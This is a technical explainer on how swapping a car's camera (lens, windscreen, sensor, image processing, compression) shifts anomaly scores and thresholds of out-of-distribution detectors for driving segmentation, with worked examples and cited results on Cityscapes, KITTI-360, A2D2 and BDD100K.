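# How a change of camera degrades out-of-distribution detection in driving datasets

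## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives an image, region or pixel an anomaly score, which is higher the less the input resembles the training data. Driving systems need one because a perception network assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. It will label a sofa on the motorway as road, car or something else on its list, often with high confidence. The detector runs alongside the network, and when the anomaly score passes a threshold, the system can slow down, warn the driver or hand over control.

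Suppose an engineer tunes an OOD detector on recordings from one car's front camera and sets the threshold so that ordinary road rarely triggers it. The manufacturer then installs the same software in a second car with a different camera. On the same street, in the same weather, the OOD detector now flags bare asphalt. To a person, the two recordings show the same road, perhaps a little warmer in colour or softer at the edges, but the pixel values differ, and so do the detector's scores. The engineer needs to know whether the detector can no longer tell a sofa from asphalt, or whether it still can and only the threshold is wrong.

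Some OOD detectors judge whole images, so they can flag a frame as unusual but can't identify which part of it is unusual. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a typical procedure. An image encoder turns each image in a fixed collection of familiar images into features, a list of numbers that represents the image. A statistical model then learns how those features are distributed. Each new image gets a score for how well its features fit the model, and a threshold on that score determines whether the image is classed as OOD.

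Anomaly segmentation does the same job for every pixel. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used benchmark for it. The known classes are the 19 evaluation classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes used to train most road segmentation networks. An anomaly is an object that fits none of these classes, so a car in an unusual colour does not count. The RoadAnomaly21 part of the benchmark has 100 images from the web with 26 types of anomaly, such as animals and unfamiliar vehicles. Annotators mark ambiguous regions as void, including some that are ambiguous because the scene looks so different from Cityscapes, and the evaluation skips them. This keeps the labels clean, but it may also drop some of the regions that a change of data source makes hardest.

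### Four kinds of shift

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the training data by the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and their classes Y, and distinguishes two ways test data can depart from it. In a semantic shift, P(Y) changes, typically because a new class appears, and P(X) changes with it. In a covariate shift, only the look of the input changes and the classes stay the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift more strictly, requiring that P(X) changes while P(Y | X) does not, so a given picture keeps the same label.

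Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, give the example of a kangaroo in a city street, which is a semantic shift for a network trained on ordinary urban traffic. The same street at night is a covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of shift as independent axes, and a kangaroo at night would be shifted on both.

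Researchers use "semantic shift" in different ways. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) reserve it for known objects in odd states, such as an overturned truck, and call the appearance of a new class "novelty". Most of the OOD literature uses "semantic shift" as Yang and colleagues do.

Sensor shift is the covariate shift that comes from a different camera, lens, image processing or mounting. Ferreira and colleagues list hardware faults such as shifted pixels and noise, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) names sensor characteristics alongside weather and lighting. Sensor shift can also occur without a fault, since any stage between the lens and the finished image can contribute. Researchers disagree on whether readable images from a new camera should count as OOD. *Ranked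 Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, uses "full-spectrum" benchmarks, which treat covariate-shifted images as in-distribution.

Domain shift is the broadest of the four terms and covers any difference between the training and test sources, including place, weather, camera and labelling. Most published driving results concern domain shift. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025), for example, methods trained on German data produced many false positives on Indian roads, and even more at night. The paper bases this finding on a visual comparison of example frames and attributes the errors to traffic and scene layout. The recording equipment also differed, so the comparison cannot show how many of the false positives the change of camera caused.

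### Where the anomaly score comes from

The simplest anomaly scores use the network's class probabilities. A classifier outputs one raw number $z_c$ per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using only the largest probability, with a lower value giving a higher anomaly score. They warned against reading this probability as real confidence, because their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The method still works because familiar images tend to get even higher values, and detection depends only on the ordering. For segmentation, the same calculation runs at every pixel. A new camera can disrupt this method if its images make the network less sure about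 ordinary road.

Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training data in feature space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the features $f(x)$ from the layer just before the class outputs, compute the mean training feature $\mu_c$ of each class, and estimate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

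$$s(x) = \min_c \, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Lee and colleagues use the negative of this quantity as a confidence score. They used small photographs in 100 classes as the familiar data and set the cut-off to accept 95% of them. Their full method then rejected 90.9% of images from a separate collection of scene photographs, while ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, rejected 45.6%.

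The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales distance by the spread of the training data. Ignoring correlations, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the score if the feature's training variance is 4, and 100 if it is 0.01. This helps to find odd objects but can cause problems when all the training images come from one camera. Features that respond to colour rendering or noise may then hardly vary in training, so a second camera that shifts them slightly can raise the score a great deal even when the scene contains no new object. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version of the score that ignores class labels worked almost as well as the original. This suggests that the score responds to departures from the training images in general, and that an unknown class is only one possible cause.

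Reconstruction methods use a generative network to rebuild the input image, then score each pixel by how much the rebuilt image differs from the real one. Chan and colleagues explain that the network should reproduce known objects better than unknown ones, so a dog on the road should get a higher anomaly score than the road around it. The method depends on a comparison that ignores harmless differences. If the rebuilt image keeps the colours and sharpness of the training camera, a new camera's entire image may appear badly reconstructed.

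### The metrics

*Random Walk on Pixel Manifolds for Anomaly Segmentation of Complex Driving Scenes* (2024) lists AUROC, AP and FPR95 as the standard measures in this field. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of positives flagged against the share of negatives flagged as the threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The positives are usually anomalies, but some studies use the perception network's errors instead. Ferreira and colleagues favour errors, arguing that OOD inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always safe.

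AP, or average precision, is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the OOD detector flags. The chance level of AP equals the share of anomalous pixels, so an AP figure means little without it. Anomalies make up about 14% of the evaluated pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and about 0.3% in its companion RoadObstacle21, which marks obstacles on the road surface. Chan and colleagues report that the Mahalanobis score has an AP of 20.0% on RoadAnomaly21, which is close to chance, and 20.9% on RoadObstacle21, which is nearly seventy times the chance level.

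FPR95 is the share of known content wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalies in the test set. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports that papers disagree about which class is positive. When known content is the positive class, FPR95 instead means the share of anomalies missed when the threshold accepts 95% of known content.

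The last measure, mIoU, evaluates the segmentation network, not the OOD detector. For each known class, the area where prediction and ground truth overlap is divided by the area that either covers, and the results are averaged over the classes. Ferreira and colleagues quote 84.5% as the best Cityscapes result on the leaderboard they consulted. If mIoU falls with a new camera, the network is segmenting the known classes less accurately, regardless of how the anomaly scores change.

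Chan and colleagues ran the same methods on LostAndFound, which has the same recording set-up as Cityscapes, and on the web images of RoadAnomaly21. All figures are percentages.

| Method | LostAndFound AP | LostAndFound FPR95 | RoadAnomaly21 AP | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.8 | 95 | 14 | 95 |
| Maximum softmax | 30.1 | 33.2 | 28.0 | 72.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 12.9 | 20.0 | 87.0 |
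| Image resynthesis | 57.1 | 8.8 | 52.3 | 25.9 |

The Mahalanobis score performs well on one test set and is nearly useless on the other. Chan and colleagues attribute this to domain shift, which they say typically hurts methods that rely on statistics of the Cityscapes images. That is plausible given the formula, but the test sets also differ in the kind and size of their objects and in how much of the image is scored, so the table can't be used to calculate how much of the drop is due to the camera.

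### Losing the ranking and losing the threshold

A small calculation shows two different ways a new camera can do harm. In this example, the anomaly scores of known content follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of anomalies follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 1.355 is 1.645 standard deviations below the anomalies' mean, so it catches 95% of them. It also flags 8.8% of known content. The AUROC is 0.983. The camera then changes, but the threshold stays the same.

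| Effect of the new camera | AUROC | FPR95 (threshold reset on test data) | Known content flagged at the old threshold | Anomalies caught at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original camera) | 0.983 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 95% |
| Raises only known scores by 1 | 0.921 | 36% | 36% | 95% |
| Raises all scores by 1 | 0.983 | 8.8% | 36% | 99.6% |
| Lowers all scores by 1 | 0.983 | 8.8% | 0.9% | 74% |

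When only the known scores rise, ordinary road overlaps more with the anomalies, and both AUROC and FPR95 get worse. When all scores rise by the same amount, their order stays the same, so neither metric changes. But the car's software still uses the old threshold, so its false positive rate rises from 8.8% to 36%. A uniform drop is less noticeable and arguably worse, because false alarms almost vanish while about a quarter of the anomalies go undetected. FPR95 doesn't reflect either uniform shift because it sets a new threshold on each test set using labelled anomalies, which a car on the road doesn't have.

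Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to the practice for this reason. A deployed system needs a single threshold, so they recommend setting it on familiar data or a separate validation set, then keeping it for every test. The results can differ greatly. With a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, ODIN missed 4.3% of the unfamiliar images in one dataset and 50.9% in another.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measured a threshold failure directly, but it used small everyday photographs and a method for detecting images that someone has altered to fool a classifier. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms on clean images, the rate stayed near 5% under mild changes of brightness and contrast but rose well above that under severe pixelation and noise. Recomputing the threshold from harmless images with the same degradation brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4% in all five conditions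 tested. This requires a large enough sample, because with 100 calibration images the false alarm rate averaged 5.25% but had a standard deviation of two percentage points. In driving video, 100 successive frames would carry less information than 100 separate photographs because the frames are so similar.

Resetting the threshold can restore an OOD detector's false alarm rate without restoring its ability to catch anomalies. Suppose the engineer resets the threshold so that the second car flags 8.8% of known content, as the first does. In the example, the new threshold is 2.355 whether the camera raised all the scores or only those of known content. The detector again catches 95% of anomalies if all the scores rose, but only 74% if just the known ones did. The engineer cannot tell which happened from recordings of ordinary road.

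## How two cameras turn the same scene into different inputs

Before an image reaches the perception network, light passes through the windscreen and lens, the sensor turns it into numbers, and the image signal processor (ISP) turns those numbers into a viewable picture. Software then usually compresses and resizes the picture. Camera makers choose differently at every stage, so two cameras on the same car can record the same street with different edges, textures and colours.

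Researchers have measured how several of these stages individually affect recognition, meaning how well a network segments a scene or finds objects of known classes. They did not measure OOD detection in these experiments, so any effect on anomaly scores is inferred from the mechanism.

### The lens and the windscreen

A camera lens spreads the light from each point in the scene over a small patch of the sensor, so each pixel becomes a weighted average of its surroundings. The shape of this patch is called the point spread function (PSF). Suppose the brightness at the edge of a kerb rises by 100 units from one pixel to the next. A filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels responds with 100. If blur spreads the rise evenly over four steps, the strongest response is 25. Asphalt grain loses more contrast than the kerb edge, because specks only a pixel or two wide largely average out.

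A lens's point spread function (PSF) varies across the frame. *SOLAS* (2025), a study of simulated lenses, added lens blur to fisheye driving scenes and measured MTF50, the fineness of detail at which contrast drops to half. MTF50 started between 0.2 and 0.25 cycles per pixel. The lens left the centre of the image largely intact but lowered MTF50 by 0.057 in the middle region and by 0.086 at the edge, where it had been about 0.2. The PSF also varies with colour, which leaves coloured fringes along edges. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) applied realistic PSFs of this kind to ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and found that networks differed widely in robustness.

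Lenses also bend straight lines (distortion) and darken the corners of the image (vignetting). In a simple lens, brightness is proportional to the fourth power of the cosine of the angle from the axis, so at 30 degrees it is 56% of its value at the center. An image signal processor can brighten the corners to compensate, but this also amplifies the noise there.

A windscreen acts as an extra lens, and each windscreen has its own flaws. In *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023) described simulated windscreens by three numbers, one for defocus and two for astigmatism, which blurs some directions more than others. From these numbers they computed a point spread function, which describes how a single point of light spreads out in the image, and applied it to test images. One of their segmentation networks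 was trained on KITTI, a German driving dataset whose camera sat on the car roof, so its training images contained no windscreen blur.

As the blur increased, the network's accuracy and confidence both fell, but accuracy fell more, so the network became more overconfident. Defocus did more harm than astigmatism. Low confidence mostly occurs at the borders between classes, and blur softens these borders. An anomaly score based on the largest softmax probability would therefore tend to rise along the outlines of ordinary cars and kerbs. It would stay low where the network was wrong but still confident.

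Images sharper than those a network was trained on can also reduce its accuracy. In *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving*, Wolf, Braun and Ulrich (2024) added simulated windscreen blur of varying strength to images from A2D2, a driving dataset recorded without a windscreen. They trained a segmentation network on 5,400 images and tested it on 1,350. The mIoU peaked at about 67% at the training set's average blur and was lower for both sharper and blurrier images. The network's confidence was also most reliable near that average.

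Automotive suppliers have begun to specify sharpness as the contrast at one level of detail. In the A2D2 experiment, this figure had a rank correlation of 0.54 with mIoU, while the Strehl ratio, which summarises contrast over all levels of detail, reached 0.75. Two windscreens can therefore meet the same sharpness requirement and still affect the network differently. Wolf and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the blur and adjust the confidence to match. This reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by only about 0.025 percentage points more than an adjustment that ignored the optics.

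Optics can also change without removing the information a network needs. Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon (2025), in *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*, simulated four lens apertures (the openings that admit light), the largest with 3.6 times the area of the smallest. They applied each aperture to about 41,000 synthetic images of traffic signs, speed signs and traffic lights, and trained separate networks for each aperture. No aperture had a statistically significant advantage. But they tested each network only on the optics it was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the lens changes after training.

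### Focal length and the size of an object

Two lenses can produce very different inputs even when both are perfectly sharp. For example, the cameras in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, a driving dataset for anomaly segmentation, all use the same model of 1928 × 1208 pixel sensor but have two different lenses. Five cameras have a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees, and three have 120 degrees.

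In the pinhole approximation, which treats the lens as a tiny hole, the focal length in pixels is

$$f = \frac{W}{2\tan(\mathrm{FOV}/2)}$$

where $W$ is the image width in pixels and FOV is the horizontal field of view. This gives 1,670 pixels for the narrow lens and 557 for the wide one. An object of width $w$ at distance $d$ spans $f w/d$ pixels. A 0.3 m box at 40 m therefore spans about 12.5 pixels through the first lens and 4.2 through the second. If the box is square, it covers about 157 pixels in one image and 17 in the other. Bar-Shalom and colleagues modelled a much narrower automotive lens, with a 24.9-degree field of view, through which the same box would span about 35 pixels.

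Ordinary content also changes size. A car seen through the wide STU lens at 10 m is about as large in pixels as it would be through the narrow lens at 30 m, but it appears in a different part of the image, with different surroundings. Road texture changes scale in the same way. A network trained only on narrow-lens images has learned a relation between size, texture and position that does not hold for the wide lens. Differences in mounting height and tilt alter this relation further.

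A check against the published vertical fields of view shows that the pinhole formula is only roughly accurate for the wide lens. The alternative in the table below assumes that each degree covers the same number of pixels across the image, which is closer to the behavior of many wide-angle lenses.

| | 60-degree lens | 120-degree lens |
|---|---|---|
| Published vertical field of view | 38° | 73° |
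| Vertical field predicted by the pinhole formula | 40° | 95° |
| Vertical field predicted by equal pixels per degree | 38° | 75° |
| 0.3 m object at 40 m, pinhole formula | 12.5 pixels | 4.2 pixels |
| 0.3 m object at 40 m, equal pixels per degree | 13.8 pixels | 6.9 pixels |

The second model fits both lenses better, so the real difference in object size near the image centre is probably closer to a factor of two than three. Software can straighten a wide image into pinhole geometry, but it must stretch the outer parts. At 60 degrees from the axis, one degree then covers four times as many pixels as it does at the centre. The software fills the extra pixels by interpolation, which smooths the texture.

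*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* measured OOD detection from camera images but did not compare the two lenses. It ran four anomaly segmentation methods on the front camera and scored them at the points measured by a laser scanner (LiDAR). AUROC ranged from 87% to 91%, AP from 27% to 37%, and FPR95 from 62% to 78%. The false positive rates were higher than on camera-only benchmarks, which the paper attributes partly to labelling. Parking areas and the backs of traffic signs, for example, are unlabelled in Cityscapes but count as known content in the STU evaluation. Another cause is misalignment between the laser points and the image. The camera's own contribution therefore can't be determined from these figures.

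### The sensor

Each pixel on a colour sensor sits behind a filter and records only one colour. The usual pattern repeats one red, two green and one blue pixel. Some automotive sensors instead use one red and three clear pixels (RCCC), which lets in more light but doesn't capture full colour. Sensors also differ in pixel size, noise and dynamic range. Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light a sensor can record at the same time. When a scene exceeds it, a bright sky can turn plain white or noise can hide the texture in a shadow.

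Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, tested several of these differences with a design close to a real camera swap. They simulated the light in computer-generated city scenes and how an automotive sensor would record it, then changed one camera property at a time. They trained an object detector on 3,000 images from one simulated camera and tested it on images from another. They measured average precision (AP) for detecting cars, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it varied by less than about 0.01 between repeated training runs.

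The sensor area stayed fixed, so larger pixels meant a coarser image. An object detector trained on one pixel size worked well with pixels half as large but poorly with larger ones. Some of the loss in performance would remain even after retraining, because coarse images contain less detail. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) trained a separate network for each pixel size from 1.5 to 6 micrometres, and the distance at which average precision fell to 0.50 still varied between 55 and 110 m.

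The colour filter had little effect on car detection when Liu and colleagues trained and tested on every combination of monochrome, RGB and RCCC sensors. AP stayed between 0.786 and 0.795, apparently because the network detected cars by their shape. An anomaly score might be less stable, because features that contribute little to detecting cars can still affect an image's distance from the training data.

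Bit depth, which sets how many brightness levels each pixel can have, had a much larger effect. The table shows the AP for raw RGB images, before conversion to full colour.

| Tested on | Trained on 8-bit | Trained on 10-bit | Trained on 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.375 | 0.213 | 0.091 |
| 10-bit | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| 16-bit | 0.034 | 0.718 | 0.792 |

The 10-bit and 16-bit cameras performed equally well when the training and test images came from the same camera, but swapping cameras after training lowered performance by 0.07 to 0.10. Poor image quality cannot explain this drop, because a network trained on either camera's images did well on them. The 8-bit camera also had few brightness levels to represent details in shadow. In a scene with a bright sky, a car in shadow occupied only about the lowest 30 levels.

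Exposure showed the opposite pattern. One method set the exposure from the whole image, so a bright sky could make the road too dark. The object detector scored only 0.71 on these images, even after training on images exposed the same way. The same network scored 0.77 on images whose exposure favoured the centre, close to the 0.79 of a network trained on such images. Most of the drop in score therefore came from the poor test images rather than from the mismatch between training and test exposure.

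In dim light, a camera can raise its gain, which amplifies both signal and noise. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured the noise of a real camera with its lens covered, then added matching noise to their synthetic images. Gains of up to 40 dB had little effect on object detection, although a few comparisons at 40 dB showed statistically significant differences. At 48 dB, accuracy clearly fell for every aperture. As with the apertures, each network was trained on images with the same noise level as its test images. An OOD detector trained only on clean images might be affected at a much lower gain.

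### The image signal processor

The ISP first fills in the two missing colours at each pixel, a step called demosaicing. The choice of algorithm affects fine edges, and errors can appear as false colours. White balance then scales the colour channels and colour correction mixes them, which can make the same asphalt look warmer or cooler. Denoising removes grain and some real texture. Sharpening exaggerates edges and can leave pale or dark outlines beside them.

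The tone curve changes contrast by different amounts in different parts of the image. A common version raises the sensor value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2. An edge in shadow between 0.01 and 0.02 then runs from 0.123 to 0.169, about 4.6 times its height before. An edge between 0.8 and 0.9 shrinks to about half its height. If a second camera uses a different curve, a filter responds differently to the same kerb, and the change depends on whether the kerb is in sun or shade.

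Liu and colleagues varied the exponent of this curve. The object detector performed about equally well over a range of exponents when training and test images used the same one. A change from 0.2 to 0.3 between training and test images had little effect, but larger changes, such as from 0.1 to 0.3, caused a marked drop in performance.

*Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection* (2023) found a similar problem using real raw images. It varied eight ISP stages, including demosaicing, denoising and local tone mapping, and tested 14 object detection models on two datasets, one of them from a driver-assistance setting. Departing from the default ISP lowered performance, more for some models than for others. Training on images with varied ISP settings made the models more robust.

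Other studies found that the ISP matters little. *Exploring the Viability of Bypassing the Image Signal Processor* (2023) reports that removing the ISP had a negligible effect on object detection for autonomous vehicles. In *Same Scene, Different Pipeline*, Vijayakumar, Brophy and colleagues (2026) found that object detectors that predict all boxes in a single pass worked as well at night on raw images as on images from the default ISP. How much the ISP mattered depended on the network design, and accuracy fell with distance under every version of the ISP.

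These findings need not conflict. A network can learn to recognise objects in many kinds of rendering and still depend on the kind it was trained on, as Liu and colleagues found for the tone curve. The engineer with two cars is concerned only with the harm from changing the ISP, which is a separate question from whether an ISP is useful.

An ISP can also vary its settings from image to image. *POS-ISP* (2026) chooses them automatically to help an object detector. In its experiments, applying settings chosen for normally lit images to dark ones made object detection worse and left some images underexposed or flat. Two cars with identical hardware could therefore produce different images of the same scene if their ISPs chose different settings for it.

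However, a change of sensor does not always cause a large loss. *UniISP* (2026) trained an ISP on raw images from a Sony camera and applied it to images from a Nikon. Object detection on the Nikon images, which showed dark outdoor scenes, reached an mAP (AP averaged over classes) of 32.1, 2.1 points below the baseline that used raw images. Both were consumer cameras, so the result can't be applied directly to a car's front camera.

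### Compression and resizing

Lossy compression saves space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice. Strong compression flattens faint texture, leaves ripples beside sharp edges and can make the borders of small square blocks visible. Among driving datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes distribute lossless images, while the American dataset BDD uses JPEG and STU stores H.264 video. In STU, number plates are also blurred and faces are replaced with artificial ones to protect privacy, so the finished recording differs from what the car's own network would receive.

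There is little evidence on the effect of compression alone. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) trained a network to predict image quality, which is a different task from driving perception. The training images had passed through one ISP and JPEG compression at quality 90. A new denoiser changed the noise and made the predictions less accurate, especially at high sensor sensitivity. At JPEG quality 10, a small amount of retraining on the new images brought the correlation with the correct scores to 0.98. The compressed images still contained the information needed, at least for that task, but the network had to be retrained on examples of the new compression to use it.

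Resizing changes the size of objects in the image again. If software halves the width and height of the STU images, the box at 40 m shrinks from 12.5 to about 6.3 pixels in the narrow view and from 4.2 to 2.1 in the wide one. Resizing by averaging neighbouring pixels also reduces noise, while the simpler method of dropping pixels keeps the noise and can turn fine texture into false patterns.

### How the change reaches the anomaly score

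The first layers of a typical network apply small filters that respond to edges, colours and texture. Many networks then use batch normalisation, which standardises each filter's response $x$ by subtracting a mean $\mu$ and dividing by a standard deviation $\sigma$. The network estimates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ during training and normally keeps using those estimates after deployment. On images from the training camera, $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

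Suppose a new camera changes the contrast and colour so that the standardised feature becomes $z' = 1.5z + 1$. The stored statistics no longer match. The expected squared distance from the training mean used to be 1, and is now

$$E[(1.5z+1)^2] = 1.5^2 \cdot 1 + 1^2 = 3.25$$

Ordinary content now lies more than three times as far from the training data by this measure, although no new object has appeared. If the feature follows a normal distribution, a threshold on squared distance that originally flagged 5% of known content now flags about 29%. The problem grows when a score sums many features, as the Mahalanobis distance does. With 100 independent features that all change in this way, the average score rises from 100 to 325, and almost all known content exceeds the original 5% false-alarm threshold of about 124.

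The camera change can also worsen the ranking. An unknown object whose feature lies at −2 has a squared distance of 4. After the change, its feature is still $1.5 \times (-2) + 1 = -2$, so its score stays at 4, while the average score for known content rises from 1 to 3.25. This shrinks the gap between them from 3 to 0.75.

Blur can instead shrink distances. If it halves a standardised feature's deviations without shifting its mean, the expected squared distance of known content falls from 1 to 0.25. An anomaly moves from 3 to 1.5 original standard deviations from the mean, and its squared distance drops from 9 to 2.25. This is below the old 5% threshold of 3.84 for a single feature, so the OOD detector now misses the anomaly. False alarms on ordinary road also become rarer, which hides the drop in detection.

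These calculations simplify real networks, whose features are correlated and whose later layers can suppress or magnify an early change. The direction and size of the effect therefore have to be measured, which requires test images that accurately show what a second camera would have recorded.

### Simulating a different camera accurately

*Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) describes a camera's image signal processor (ISP) as a function $\Phi$ that turns raw sensor data $x_{\text{raw}}$ into a finished image $v = \Phi(x_{\text{raw}})$. A camera with a different ISP applies another function, $\tilde\Phi$. A simulated test image is physically faithful if $\tilde\Phi$ could have produced it from some raw recording.

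A common shortcut is to add random noise to finished images, but the results may not meet this condition. In a real camera, noise arises at the sensor. Demosaicing then spreads it to neighbouring pixels, denoising smooths it, and the tone curve amplifies it in the shadows. The noise in a finished image therefore forms small patches and varies with brightness, unlike noise added independently to each pixel at the end. Bar-Shalom and colleagues added independent noise, so their finding that gains up to 40 dB do little harm may not hold for noise that has passed through an ISP.

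The windscreen simulations have a related limitation. Wolf and colleagues applied blur to finished images, which softens the scene and any recorded noise together. A real windscreen blurs the light before it reaches the sensor. The noise enters afterwards and stays sharp, and the ISP may then sharpen both the scene and the noise. Their PSF agreed well with measurements of a real windscreen sample, but the texture of the simulated images may still differ from that of a real recording.

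Collecting images with several real cameras avoids these errors, but it is expensive and covers only the cameras and settings the researchers chose. Oala and colleagues instead process the same raw recordings through different software versions of the ISP. Because the scene and sensor data are the same, any change in the network's output must come from the processing. Their ISP models are also differentiable, so researchers can calculate how a small change in, say, white balance would alter the network's error and find the settings that increase that error most.

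They released 1,488 calibrated raw recordings from microscopes and drones, together with 17,856 images from twelve ISP configurations. The method cannot reproduce a different lens or sensor, only a different ISP. The simulation by Liu and colleagues starts with the light in the scene, so it can vary the lens, sensor, and ISP. Its scenes have labels for cars and other known classes. To test anomaly segmentation in the same way, researchers would have to add unknown objects to the scenes and render each scene through both cameras.

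## Networks trained on Cityscapes and tested on three other driving datasets

Recordings of one scene through two cameras are scarce, so researchers more often take a network trained on one driving dataset and run it on others that different teams recorded with different cameras. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) is an early direct test of how well an anomaly score works across datasets in this way.

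The experiments used three published segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. PSPNet and one version of DeepLab v3+ extract features with ResNet101, a large image network. A second version of DeepLab v3+ uses the smaller MobileNet-v2. On the Cityscapes validation images, which show cities absent from the training set, the three are about equally accurate, with an mIoU between 80% and 82.5%.

The other images came from KITTI-360, a successor to KITTI; A2D2, the Audi dataset that Wolf and colleagues used for their windscreen simulations; and BDD100K, whose images are mostly from the United States.

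| Test set | Images | Size in pixels | Place | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 500 | 2048 × 1024 | German cities | 19 evaluation classes |
| KITTI-360 training | 49,004 | 1408 × 376 | Karlsruhe | Built on the Cityscapes scheme |
| KITTI-360 validation | 12,276 | 1408 × 376 | Karlsruhe | Built on the Cityscapes scheme |
| A2D2 | 41,277 | 1920 × 1208 | Southern Germany | 38 classes, some finer than in Cityscapes |
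| BDD100K USA | 3,281 | 1280 × 720 | West and east coasts | Same 19 classes as Cityscapes |
| BDD100K Israel | 362 | 1280 × 720 | Eight districts | Same 19 classes as Cityscapes |

### Rejecting pixels by distance

Henriksson and colleagues collected output vectors from correctly classified pixels in the Cityscapes training images. Each vector holds the 19 class probabilities at one pixel. They took up to a million vectors per class and at most 10,000 from any one image, then computed the mean and covariance matrix of each class's vectors. A new pixel's anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance from its output vector to the mean of the class the network predicts for that pixel. Lee and colleagues instead measured distance in the network's internal features and used one covariance matrix for all classes.

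The score depends only on the network's class probabilities, so it doesn't change if a new camera shifts the internal features but leaves those probabilities the same. It usually rises if the network's predictions for ordinary asphalt become less confident.

The system keeps a pixel's prediction if the score is below a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that it keeps. Risk is 1 − IoU, calculated on the kept pixels only.

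In a hypothetical image with 1,000 labelled pixels, the network correctly labels 90 as car, wrongly labels 10 others as car and misses 10 real car pixels. The IoU for cars is 90/110, so the risk (1 − IoU) at full coverage is 18.2%. A threshold then rejects 50 pixels: five of the false car pixels, five of the missed ones, four correct car pixels and 36 correct pixels of other classes. Coverage falls to 95% and risk to 10.4%. If all 50 rejected pixels had been correctly labelled cars, risk would have risen to 33%.

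Repeating this at many thresholds gives a risk-coverage curve. Henriksson's doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), reports values from one such curve for PSPNet on the Cityscapes training images. Risk starts at about 12%. Lowering it to 5% reduces coverage to 62%, and no threshold lowers risk to 2%.

The 2023 paper assumes a safety requirement of at most 15% risk with at least 50% coverage. It calls the whole test set in-distribution for a network if some threshold meets both conditions, and OOD otherwise. The limits are illustrative, and a complete perception system would face stricter ones.

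Henriksson and colleagues also tried 60 thresholds on each image, spaced between that image's smallest and largest distance, and then averaged the curves. They acknowledge that this is infeasible online and shows the score at its best. It also hides any uniform effect of the camera on an image's scores, because the thresholds rise and fall with them. The published results therefore probably overstate how well detection would work for an engineer who keeps a fixed threshold from the first car.

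### Results on the unfamiliar datasets

The table gives results for the two networks built on ResNet101. Coverage is the share of pixels the system can keep at 15% risk. Coverage and mIoU are percentages.

| Test set | PSPNet mIoU | PSPNet AUROC | PSPNet coverage | DeepLab mIoU | DeepLab AUROC | DeepLab coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 82.5 | 0.89 | 99.2 | 81.0 | 0.88 | 98.7 |
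| KITTI-360 training | 74.4 | 0.77 | 94.6 | 76.1 | 0.80 | 98.3 |
| KITTI-360 validation | 72.8 | 0.76 | 86.2 | 74.7 | 0.79 | 93.5 |
| A2D2 | 59.4 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 68.8 | 0.69 | 42.7 |
| BDD100K USA | 46.9 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 57.5 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| BDD100K Israel | 45.1 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 57.3 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

AUROC here measures how well the score separates misclassified pixels from correctly classified ones, not how well it detects unknown objects, such as a sofa on the motorway. An OOD detector could rank errors along the outlines of familiar cars poorly and still detect the sofa, or rank those errors well and miss it.

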